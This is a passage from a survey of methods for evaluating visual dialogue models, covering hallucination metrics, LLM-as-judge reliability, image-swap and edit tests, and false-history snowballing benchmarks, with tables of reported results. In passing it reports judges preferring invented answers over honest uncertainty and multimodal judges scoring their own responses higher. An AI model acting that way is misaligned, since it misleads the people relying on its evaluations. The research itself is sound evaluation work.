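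| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.32 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For two of the four models, CHAIRᵢ was clearly lower when people found more hallucinations. Part of the reason is that CHAIRᵢ is a ratio, while the human score is a count. A longer conversation gives a model more chances both to hallucinate and to mention objects that are there. Using the raw count helps a lot for LLaVA-1.5 but hardly at all for InternVL3. CHAIR also can't detect errors that don't involve an absent object. Of the errors people marked, 62% were invented objects, 20% were wrong attributes and 15% were wrong relations.

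The scene-graph metric is the most consistent of the three, but its agreement with people is weak. With 50 images, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the one for Qwen3-VL doesn't. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only 11% of the variation in the human counts. Some of that may reflect length, since long conversations raise both the metric's score and the human counts. Gaps in the photo's annotations are more likely to be the main problem than errors in converting replies into graphs. The metric treats anything the annotators left out as invented, while 210 of the 231 facts that the language model extracted in a check were correct.

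The metric also needs a whole conversation, so it isn't suited to scoring single replies. To follow hallucination from turn to turn, Li and colleagues switched to VALOR, which measures the share of objects in a reply that appear in the image. A reply like "No." names no objects, so again there is nothing to count.

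## Can a language model judge whether a reply fits the image?

CHAIR and CLIPScore are of little use for scoring the reply "No." because their input doesn't include the question. A model judge gets both the question and the reply, so it can interpret "No." as the claim that the man is not wearing a hat. A text-only judge can detect a disagreement between this claim and a reference, but it can't check either against the photo. A multimodal judge also gets the image, so in principle it can detect a false statement that no reference covers.

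### How LAVE scores a reply

LAVE, one of the judges that agreed well with human raters on VDAct, is text-only. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, designed it for short answers to single questions about photos. It works as follows:

1. A program discards rare reference answers, meaning those that people gave less than 25% as often as the most common one. If six people wrote "white", three "cream" and one "grey", it drops "grey".
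2. The prompt tells a language model to rate the answer from 1 (incorrect) to 3 (correct), and to explain its reasons before giving the rating. The middle rating allows for incomplete answers and ambiguous questions.
3. Eight worked examples follow, each with a question, references, an answer, an explanation and a rating. Yes/no questions have their own set of examples because they are especially hard to rate.
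4. The new question, its references and the system's answer come last. The model writes an explanation and a rating r.
5. A program converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1: score = (r − 1)/2.

If the reference for the earlier photo of the man with the red cup is "the man is holding a red cup", a competent judge gives "he has a red cup" a 3 and "the man is holding a blue cup" a 1. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR ranked the false reply higher because it repeated more of the reference. The judge can avoid this error by ignoring the repeated words and comparing the colours.

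But its scores still depend on the reference's content. The table shows how a judge that understood every sentence perfectly would score replies against three references for the same photo.

| Reference | "he has a red cup" (true) | "the man is holding a blue cup" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| the man is holding a red cup | 1 | 0 |
| the man is holding a blue cup (a mistake) | 0 | 1 |
| the man is holding a cup | same score as the false reply | same score as the true reply |

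Mistakes like the one in the second row do occur. Mañas and colleagues had people judge about 22,000 answers. The judges saw the photo but not the references. In 379 cases, about 1.7% of the total, the answer matched several references, yet at least four of its five judges called it wrong. Some of these judges may have been mistaken, so the rate of reference errors is probably lower than 1.7%.

The next table gives Spearman correlations with the human judgements. The last two columns cover the BLIP-2 model's answers to questions from two datasets.

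| Metric | All answers | Ten references per question | One reference per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| CIDEr | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LAVE, using GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

LAVE's lead over CIDEr is small overall but larger when there is only one reference, because CIDEr then has fewer wordings to compare a reply against. LAVE's lead over METEOR is much larger on VDAct, where the answers are whole sentences.

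The judge also makes mistakes. When one system answered "sink" to the question "What is this kind of sink called?", GPT-3.5 accepted the answer as correct. In tests with another language model, adding a human-written caption of the photo to the prompt barely changed LAVE's overall correlation (from 0.667 to 0.669), though it helped slightly when there was only one reference.

### Giving the judge the image

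*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) prints a prompt for multimodal judges in which the judge analyses the image, uses that analysis to evaluate the response, and then gives a score. The rubric covers relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and "granularity". A single score on this rubric mixes accuracy with richness of detail, much as the AVSD raters' single score mixed correctness with naturalness.

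Multimodal judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Social Caption* (2026), which tests how well models understand social situations, agreement between judges and people, measured by F1, ranged from 75% to 94% across criteria. Pairs of people averaged 85% to 87%. But agreement alone doesn't show that a judge used the image, just as a correct answer doesn't show that a dialogue system used it.

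Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave judges a question and two answers, and measured how often the judges chose the answer people preferred, first with the image and then without it.

| Judge | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% |
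| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% |

The image hardly mattered, perhaps because the judges ignored it or because the text alone usually revealed which answer people would prefer. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. People had preferred that answer in 68% of pairs. When GPT-4o acted as a judge, it agreed with people on 85.3% of those pairs but only 26.3% of the rest, far worse than chance.

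In one such pair, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, and the other gives an invented name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model replied that the image didn't show a name when asked the question directly. This is a serious fault for visual dialogue, because it penalizes a system for an honest "I can't tell".

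Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the preference. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between GPT-4o's two agreement rates fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. To reduce the preference, they have the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one text, and compare the original answers with the merged text. This raised GPT-4o's overall agreement to 75.8%. Its agreement on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer rose to 45.3%, still below chance.

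### Blank and swapped images

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on questions they had selected to require the image. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again with the image replaced by a black rectangle or by an unrelated picture. If the score falls from y to y′, the loss is

(y − y′) / (y − 1)

and a rise counts as zero. A fall from 9 to 7 is therefore a loss of 0.25, and a fall from 9 to 1 is a loss of 1. The table gives the average loss for some of the judges.

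| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Even leading models differ widely in how much they penalize a reply that doesn't fit the image. GPT-5.1 deducted only 30% of the available points when the image was unrelated to the reply. LLaVA-Critic did even worse, although its developers trained it specifically to evaluate responses.

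A judge might keep its score when the image is replaced with a black one because the prompt requires a number. Lee and colleagues therefore let three of the judges answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 17% of the samples, and leaving those samples out changed its overall result only slightly. Prompts that told the judges to inspect the question, image and response separately helped somewhat.

However, a score that changes with the image doesn't prove that the judge checked the reply properly. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), judges labelled texts that came with an irrelevant image, which the guidelines told them to disregard. The image still made their labels less stable.

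### Judges that miss planted errors

An unrelated picture is also an easy mismatch to notice. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested whether models notice smaller errors. They took good responses to questions about images and changed a detail, for example turning a red car blue or a dalmatian into a labrador. Human reviewers confirmed that each change deserved a lower score. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table gives the share of errors the judges missed.

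| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-397B | Range for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one response, simple prompt | 32.3% | 40.6% | 32.3–44.1% |
| Score one response on separate criteria | 27.8% | 33.3% | 24.6–33.3% |
| Choose between the correct and faulty responses | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.1–22.8% |
| Score one response, given the correct one | 15.1% | 21.8% | 15.1–21.8% |

What counts as a missed error depends on the method. When the judge scored responses individually, it missed an error if it gave the faulty version the same score as the correct one. When it compared responses, it missed the error if it did not choose the correct one. When it had a reference, it missed the error if it gave the faulty response full marks.

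The results for single responses are worse than they look, because scores also changed when nothing important was wrong. Khan and colleagues set aside changes that the reviewers considered harmless, such as paraphrases. With the simple prompt, Gemini's score changed for 56.6% of these and 67.7% of the real errors, so a changed score is weak evidence that Gemini detected an error.

Comparing two responses works better for finding errors, but Gemini called the two versions equally good for only 14.6% of the harmless changes. If two dialogue systems give the same true answer in different words, a judge used this way will usually still rate one above the other.

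### A plausible explanation makes wrong answers look right

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The judges were given an image, a question and an answer, and had to accept or reject the answer without a reference. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. In some trials, the answer came with a short explanation supporting it.

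| Average of 14 judges | Answer only | With a plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more lenient towards all answers. To separate leniency from skill, Cai and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

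Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and a higher d′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The averages in the table give a d′ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them. With explanations, the judges were about as good at telling the answers apart, but they lowered their standard for accepting one.

This can distort a comparison of systems. Suppose one system is right 70% of the time and never explains its answers, while another is right only 50% of the time but always explains them. A judge with the average rates above would accept 71% of the first system's answers (0.7 × 0.767 + 0.3 × 0.576) and 79% of the second's (0.5 × 0.874 + 0.5 × 0.703), so it would rank the less accurate system first.

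Two judges were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers with explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna still accepted most wrong answers, and explanations misled it on a separate set of questions.

The judges did use the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks, d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. But visual evidence can mislead a judge. On questions about which object in a photo fits a description, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with one. A red box around the wrongly chosen object lowered this to 50.3%. A judge might therefore accept a false reply from a dialogue system that marks its evidence.

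Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the effect varied a lot. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0.

### What if the judge has the same blind spots?

Using a multimodal model to judge visual understanding seems circular, because the judge is the same kind of model as the systems it scores. If both mistake a red cup for a blue one, the judge will mark the false reply as correct. The more closely the two models' mistakes match, the higher the system will score.

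Cai and colleagues' results give some support to this objection. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers, and when it judged them, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones, fewer than any other judge. One would expect this if the model interpreted the image the same way both times. But it also rejected few correct answers (7.1%), so it may just be lenient.

Judges can also approve false replies about details they perceive correctly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges with about 7 billion parameters each compare a correct response with one containing a visual error. They also asked each judge directly about the detail in question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct response in 30.5% of cases. It also got the direct question wrong in 14.0% of cases, but answered it correctly in 16.4%. For the other judge,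 these two figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. More than half of each judge's errors therefore occurred because it did not apply what it had perceived correctly. Training on such pairs reduced the second judge's total error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%.

Giving a judge a reference reply makes it less dependent on its own ability to interpret the image. In Khan and colleagues' test, this roughly halved the share of errors that Gemini missed. However, the reference was unusually helpful because the faulty response was a copy of it with one detail changed. When Khan and colleagues reworded the references, the share of errors Gemini missed rose from 15.1% to 18.8%. Using references also brings back the problems of the text-only judge, including mistakes and omissions in the references themselves.

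Labelled facts about the scene, such as the action record that VDEval summarises, cover more than a single reference answer does. They are produced independently of the judge, so they can correct its mistakes about what the scene shows. But someone has to produce them, and true statements can look false when the labels omit the relevant facts, as with the scene-graph metric.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 30% of false replies and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. The vote still misses 30% if all three judges miss the same replies.

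Agreement between judges can't show which of these cases applies. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of multi-turn dialogue, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 94.1% of the time. The judges gave models from their own family only 0.4 extra points, which was not statistically significant. But Lee and colleagues found that multimodal judges tended to give their own responses higher scores. Favouritism may therefore depend on the task, and low favouritism doesn't rule out errors that all the judges share.

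The wording of the question matters too. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare human critiques of photographs with critiques by small models. On the same pairs, one judge preferred the model's critique 9% of the time and another 81%. When asked how similar the critiques were in substance, the judges agreed with each other and with two human annotators. A narrow question seems to reduce the influence of each judge's own preferences.

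The strongest safeguard is to have people label a sample of the replies after looking at the image. This reveals the judge's error rates, which an evaluator can then use to correct its scores. If the judge accepts a share a of all replies, and rejects a share w of wrong replies and a share c of correct ones, then

estimated accuracy = (a − (1 − w)) / (w − c)

Cai and colleagues' averages for answers alone give w = 0.424 and c = 0.233. An acceptance rate of 71% then gives an accuracy of (0.71 − 0.576)/0.191, or about 70%, which is the first system's accuracy in the example above. But dividing by 0.191 multiplies any error in the acceptance rate by about five, so a judge this weak needs a very large test set. The sample must also include replies from every system under comparison, because the judge may be more lenient with some of them.

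### From single questions to conversations

Most of this evidence comes from single questions. In a conversation, the judge may need the earlier turns to identify who "he" refers to, but those turns may contain false statements. In the six-turn dialogues of Jiang, Jiang and colleagues' *MM-Snowball* (2026), for example, an early visual error can grow as the conversation continues. A judge that treats the earlier turns as fact could approve a reply that agrees with them but misdescribes the image.

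Few studies have tested judges directly on conversations, and the results are mixed. The hallucination study by Li and colleagues included MMHal, a judge based on GPT-4 that rates the severity of hallucinations. Across four models, its ratings had correlations of 0.27, −0.02, 0.20 and 0.33 with the number of hallucinations people marked. With 50 images per model, only the last is clearly distinguishable from zero. MMHal's ratings also varied more between repeated runs than the scene-graph metric's did.

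Language-model judges did better in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety in multi-turn conversations about images. For GPT-4.1's replies to two types of unsafe conversation, the judge's average scores were 2.77 and 3.01, compared with 2.81 and 3.00 from humans. However, similar averages can hide disagreements about individual replies, and recognising that a reply is unsafe is a different task from checking whether it describes the image correctly.

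Even within a conversation, a judge's agreement with humans also depends on what it has to decide. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents that use software tools over several turns. A judge and human annotators agreed fairly well on whether the agent had completed its task, with a kappa of 0.68. Their kappa for the quality of the dialogue was only 0.53, even though it was calculated with partial credit for near misses. By analogy, a judge of visual dialogue should be more reliable when asked whether one statement is true than when asked how good a conversation is.

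Different tests also give their judges different information. *Raincheck* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run multi-turn multimodal models, scores them on three sets of visual conversations. For one set, ConvBench, the judge receives a caption, the current question and two answers, but none of the earlier turns. It could not determine which of two men "he" refers to if only an earlier turn made that clear, and it would miss a reply that contradicted an earlier one. Measuring its agreement with people on such replies would require a separate test, with annotators who had both the image and the whole conversation.

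## What happens when the image or the conversation is changed?

Even a judge that made no mistakes could only establish that a reply is true. To find out whether the reply came from the image, an evaluator has to change the image or the conversation and look at a second reply. A system that uses the image should answer differently when the image changes, and should keep to what the image shows when a false statement is added to the conversation.

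### Swapping the photos

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, gave trained models the usual questions with photos taken at random from other test examples. They did this five times per question and measured how far the average score fell:

drop = score with the right photos − score with random photos

Suppose a test asks whether there is a dog in each of 100 photos, and half of the photos contain one. System A uses the photo and is right 90% of the time. When each photo is replaced with a random one, its answers are correct for the original photo only 50% of the time, by chance, so its accuracy drops by 40 points. System B always says "no", so it scores 50% both times and its accuracy doesn't drop.

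The drop also depends on how varied the answers are. If only 20 of the 100 photos contained a dog, a random photo would usually have the same answer as the original. System A would then still score 64%, a drop of 26 points. Gat and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to scale the drop. The first divides it by the gap between a perfect score and the score from always giving the most common answer, which makes different tests easier to compare. The second divides it by the score with the right photos, which gives the share of its score that a model loses. For System A in the balanced test, these figures are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

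The method works with any score. The table shows the results for VisDial, using the two ranking scores NDCG and MRR.

| Model | NDCG, right photo | NDCG, random photo | Share lost | MRR, right photo | MRR, random photo | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.560 | 0.467 | 17% | 0.661 | 0.522 | 21% |
| LS | 0.649 | 0.515 | 21% | 0.690 | 0.521 | 25% |
| LS, trained on relevance labels | 0.752 | 0.575 | 24% | 0.522 | 0.349 | 33% |

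All three models depend on the photo to some extent. FGA, the oldest, loses the smallest share of its score when the photo is changed. This suggests the opposite of what Gat and colleagues conclude from several datasets, which is that newer, more accurate models tend to use images less. Swapping the captions had almost no effect on any of the models.

Gat and colleagues' best evidence for the claim comes from VQA-CP, a set of questions about photos in which the usual answers differ between the training and test data. The most accurate model they tested, CSS, answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly with the right photo and 82.5% with a random one. CSS generates extra training examples, which also change how often each answer occurs. When they gave an older model the same mix of answers without altering any photo or question, its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost level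 with CSS at 57.9%. So CSS's improvement seems to have come from the answer frequencies.

They found a similar problem in SocialIQ, where a model is given a video of a social situation and judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true. The published baseline scored 64.8% with the right video and 63.8% with a random one. True answers tended to be positive in tone, and an off-the-shelf program that rated only the answer's sentiment scored 66.7%.

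A wrong photo can mislead a model, so the drop in its score can be larger than the benefit of seeing the right photo. LS in the table is the model that Murahari and colleagues trained on other image–text data and then on VisDial. Their text-only version had an NDCG of 0.572 and an MRR of 0.641, both higher than LS scores with a random photo. The two versions had different training, but the comparison suggests that much of the drop comes from the model following the wrong photo. The drop is still evidence that the model depends on the photo, but the visual gain over a good blind system is a better measure of how much the photo helps.

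### Editing one detail

A random photo may differ from the original in every respect, so a system that changes its answer about a cup may only have reacted to seeing a beach instead of a kitchen. Editing a single detail gives a more precise test. If someone turns the man's red cup blue, the right answer to "Is the cup red?" changes from "yes" to "no", while the man and the room stay the same.

*HallusionBench* (2023) contains 346 images, including 181 edited by hand. As *Revisit What You See* (2025) explains, the edits include flipping an image, masking part of it and changing its text, objects or colours. One of the benchmark's scores gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image.

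This strict scoring removes most of the reward for guessing. Suppose each question has two versions of an image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A system that always says "yes" gets 50% of single answers right but no complete pairs. A system that uses the image for 60% of the pairs and says "yes" to the rest gets 80% of single answers right but only 60% of the pairs, which is the share for which it used the image.

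Overlap metrics are poorly suited to such pairs. In the cup example, a system that repeats its old reply about a red cup after the edit gets the colour wrong but still has a BLEU-4 of 0.64, losing only about a third of its score.

Edited images may look unnatural, so a system could react to a blurred edge or odd lighting without detecting the new colour. A reply may also rightly stay the same when the image changes. An evaluator can address both objections by adding an edit that should not change the reply, such as recolouring the sofa. The table shows how three invented systems would answer "Is the cup red?"

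| What the system reacts to | Original photo | Cup turned blue | Sofa recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup | yes | no | yes |
| Nothing (it answers from habit) | yes | yes | yes |
| Signs of editing | yes | no | no |

All three systems are right about the original photo, and two are right about the blue cup. Only the first is right every time.

Using pairs of real photos avoids the need to edit images. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) shows two photos of decorative lanterns, one in a street scene typical of Ramadan and the other among snow and Christmas ornaments. The statement that the lantern represents Ramadan celebrations is true only of the first photo. But two real photos differ in many details, so when a system answers correctly for both, it is harder to tell which detail it used than with an edited image.

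### Putting a false description into the conversation

In VisDial and AVSD tests, the dialogue history consists of human answers, which are mostly true. In real use, the history contains the system's own replies, including its mistakes. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a visually impaired user who wants to cross a street. The model gives the right advice when the user asks only that question, but tells the user to cross after an earlier reply has misdescribed the scene.

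Their test, MMHalSnowball, contains 4,973 conversations about real photos. Each one takes three steps to build:

1. ChatGPT receives a question about a photo and its correct answer, and writes a false answer. If the boy's trousers are blue, for example, it might write "red".
2. ChatGPT writes a detailed description of the photo that supports the false answer. In a further check, it compares this description with the true one, and the researchers discard any that don't contradict the correct answer.
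3. The finished conversation presents the false description as the model's own reply to a request to describe the photo. The user then asks the original question.

Zhong and colleagues compared this with three other conditions: the question alone, the question after a true description, and the question after an exchange unrelated to the photo's contents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

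| Model | Question alone | True description | Irrelevant exchange | False description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | – | – | 52.0 |

The irrelevant exchange is a control, like recolouring the sofa. It lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.9 points for the three open models in the table, so the extra turn explains little of their drop in accuracy after the false description. The false description affected GPT-4V much less, but its figures understate how well it can answer when given the question alone, because it refused about 12% of the questions in that condition.

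The true descriptions raised the open models' accuracy by 10 to 18 points, although the models had the photo either way. A true history can therefore make a system appear to see more than it does. This matters for interpreting older results because the standard VisDial and AVSD tests supply a mostly true history. Testing the same system with true and false histories shows how much of its accuracy comes from the text.

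A system could pass the false-history test by ignoring the conversation, but then it could not work out who "he" refers to. As a control, Zhong and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence saying that the image came from a provider with a random six-digit number, and later asked who provided it. The photo doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to use the history.

They used this control to check a method that mixes a model's normal predictions with predictions made without the history. For LLaVA-1.5, the method raised accuracy from 15.0% to 32.8% after a false description, while accuracy on the six-digit numbers fell only from 92.8% to 91.5%. Simply telling the model to answer from the image lowered accuracy after a false description to 13.4%.

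### Newer models and five-turn histories

VisDiaHalBench tests false histories over longer conversations, with 5,000 dialogues of five turns each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*, report how several models answer the last question with no history, a factual history and a hallucinated one:

| Model | No history | Factual | Hallucinated |
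|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.2 | 86.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-1.6 | 69.8 | 87.5 | 38.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6 | 87.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.5 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.9 | 88.4 | 54.6 |

A newer model can be less robust to a false history. Qwen3-VL-8B beats its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by seven points without a history, but it loses 26 points when the history is false, while the older model loses eight. An evaluator who looked only at the first two columns would choose Qwen3-VL and miss this weakness.

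The false histories in VisDiaHalBench can also contain true answers and useful questions, whereas MMHalSnowball builds each false description around the answer to the final question. This may be why LLaVA-1.5 answers 30.7% of questions correctly on VisDiaHalBench but about 15% on MMHalSnowball. If so, the loss in accuracy depends partly on how much of the history is false and how directly it concerns the question.

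Li and Wang's team proposed a decoding method that uses a separate vision model to check earlier answers against the image, then reduces the attention given to the doubtful ones. The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy under false histories to 80.7%, almost the same as with no history, and lowered its accuracy under factual histories by only 1.3 points. This is a good result for the combined system, but part of the improvement comes from the second vision model.

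### A false premise, then a second look

MM-Snowball, the six-turn test by Jiang and colleagues, adds a user who assumes something false and keeps asking about it. The first turn asks about an object in the photo, and the second about finer details such as attributes and positions. The next four might go as follows for a photo of a man without a dog:

- **Turn 3, false premise:** Why is the dog running?
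- **Turn 4, pronoun:** What colour is it?
- **Turn 5, inference:** Since it is running, is it probably chasing something?
- **Turn 6, repair:** Look closely at the image again. Is there a dog?

Jiang and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 of the full set's 4,992 conversations about unedited photos. GPT-5 compared each reply with the correct answer. The table's last column gives the share of conversations in which the model was right at turns 3, 4 and 5.

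| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3–5 all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 | 41.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 | 4.2 |
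| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 | 0.0 |

The six models score within eight points of each other on the first question but differ by more than 60 points on the fifth, a gap that a test of single questions would not reveal. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B often reject the false premise when it first appears but seldom give the right answer two turns later.

Mistakes also cluster in particular conversations. If GPT-5's errors at turns 3, 4 and 5 were independent, it would get all three right in 12% of conversations (0.467 × 0.519 × 0.494), but it does so in 23%. This may be because a model that accepts the dog at turn 3 tends to keep talking about it, though some false premises may also be easier to reject than others.

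Jiang and colleagues take the recovery at turn 6 as evidence that the models still have the visual information but the false history suppresses it. That may be right, but the questions differ from turn to turn, so accuracy also depends on how hard each question is. Accuracy falls sharply at turn 2, before the false premise, probably in part because colours and positions are harder to identify than objects. GPT-5 also does better at turn 6 than at turn 1, which recovery alone would not explain.

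To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to ask the questions from turns 4 to 6 with and without the false history, as MMHalSnowball does. Testing the instruction alone would also help. Telling LLaVA-1.5 to answer from the image did not help it in Zhong's test, so the wording of turn 6 may not be what helps it here.

### How often do models mislead themselves?

Another program wrote the false descriptions, and a model might trust its own mistakes less, so Zhong and colleagues ran a small preliminary study of models' own hallucinations. They asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe images, then asked follow-up questions about hallucinations in the descriptions. On questions that the models could answer correctly on their own, more than 59% of the answers repeated the earlier hallucination.

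Those follow-up questions targeted a known mistake, which an ordinary user wouldn't always do. Li and colleagues tested a more typical case, in which simulated users hold long conversations with a goal in mind. They compared models that could see their earlier replies with models that could not. After the opening turns, about 21–25% of the objects mentioned by models without their earlier replies were absent from the photo. For models that could see their earlier replies, the rate started near 26%, rose to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation and then stayed around 30%.

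That increase is much smaller than the 50-point losses on MMHalSnowball, although the two studies measure different things. False descriptions written for a test show how far text can mislead a model, but not how often this will happen in normal use.

### Counting errors only after a success

A wrong answer to a question about an edited image, or after a false history, can have two causes. The system may have been misled, or it may never have been able to identify the object in the first place. To isolate the first cause, an evaluator can count only the questions that the system has already answered correctly. Zhong and colleagues call the result the flip rate:

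flip rate = questions answered correctly alone but falsely, as planted, after the false description / questions answered correctly alone

The flip rate was 78% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 23% for GPT-4V. It was nearly 100% for descriptions that invented an object. Descriptions that got a relation wrong, such as where one object is relative to another, misled the models less often.

Mousi and colleagues apply the same idea to statements about a single image. Their test uses 9,990 photos from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each photo has one true statement and two plausible false ones. For instance, the weapon in one photo is a traditional khanjar, a kind of dagger, and the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. The model judges each statement separately. If it accepts the true statement for a share a of the photos, and also rejects both false ones for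 a share b, then

counterfactual hallucination rate = (a − b) / a

In English, Gemma-3-27B accepted the correct description for 94% of the photos. For 19% of those, or about 18% of all photos, it also accepted at least one incompatible description. The table compares English with the average for two Arabic dialects.

| Model | True statements accepted, English | Hallucination rate, English | True statements accepted, dialects | Hallucination rate, dialects |
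|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 0.10 | 88% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94% | 0.19 | 93% | 0.32 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 0.12 | 71% | 0.15 |
| AIN | 93% | 0.14 | 97% | 0.79 |

AIN has the highest accuracy on true statements in dialect, so a test with only those statements would have ranked it first, but it also has by far the highest hallucination rate. Tossing a coin for each statement would give a hallucination rate of 0.75, because it would reject both false statements only a quarter of the time. AIN evidently accepts most statements whether or not they fit the photo.

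The opposite habit, rejecting too many statements, can make the rate misleadingly low. Fanar-Oryx has a rate of only 0.15 in dialect, but it also rejects 29% of the true statements. Mousi and colleagues therefore recommend reading the rate together with accuracy on true statements.

Both conditional rates treat a correct answer as proof that the system identified the image correctly, but the answer may have been a lucky guess. If a system knows the answers to 40% of yes/no questions and guesses the rest, it gets 70% right, including 30% by guessing. Some later "flips" will be guesses that came out differently. Asking each question several times first, as in blind tests, would remove many of these cases.

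Conditioning also gives each model a different set of questions. A weak model may answer only the easy ones correctly, which makes its rate look better than it would on the questions a stronger model can answer.

Whether a model reasons before or after it answers can also affect its judgments. Fanar-Oryx's hallucination rate on statements in dialect rose from 0.15 to 0.39 when it had to reason before judging them, and fell to 0.11 when it answered first and then gave its reasons. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly accepted a statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a photo of chicken biryani. When prompted to reason first, it identified the star anise in the photo but rejected the statement on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asia.

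This test checks statements rather than replies in a conversation, and Mousi and colleagues leave its extension to dialogue open. An evaluator could keep only the questions that a dialogue system answers correctly about the original photo, then ask them again with an edited photo or a false conversation history.

### Guessing games

An evaluator can also leave the inputs unchanged and design a task that requires information from the image. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) introduces GuessWhich, a game in which an agent called ALICE has a secret photo. A person sees a short machine-written caption and a pool of similar photos, asks ALICE nine questions about the secret photo, then clicks on photos in the pool until they find the right one. The fewer guesses the person needs, the better the team has done.

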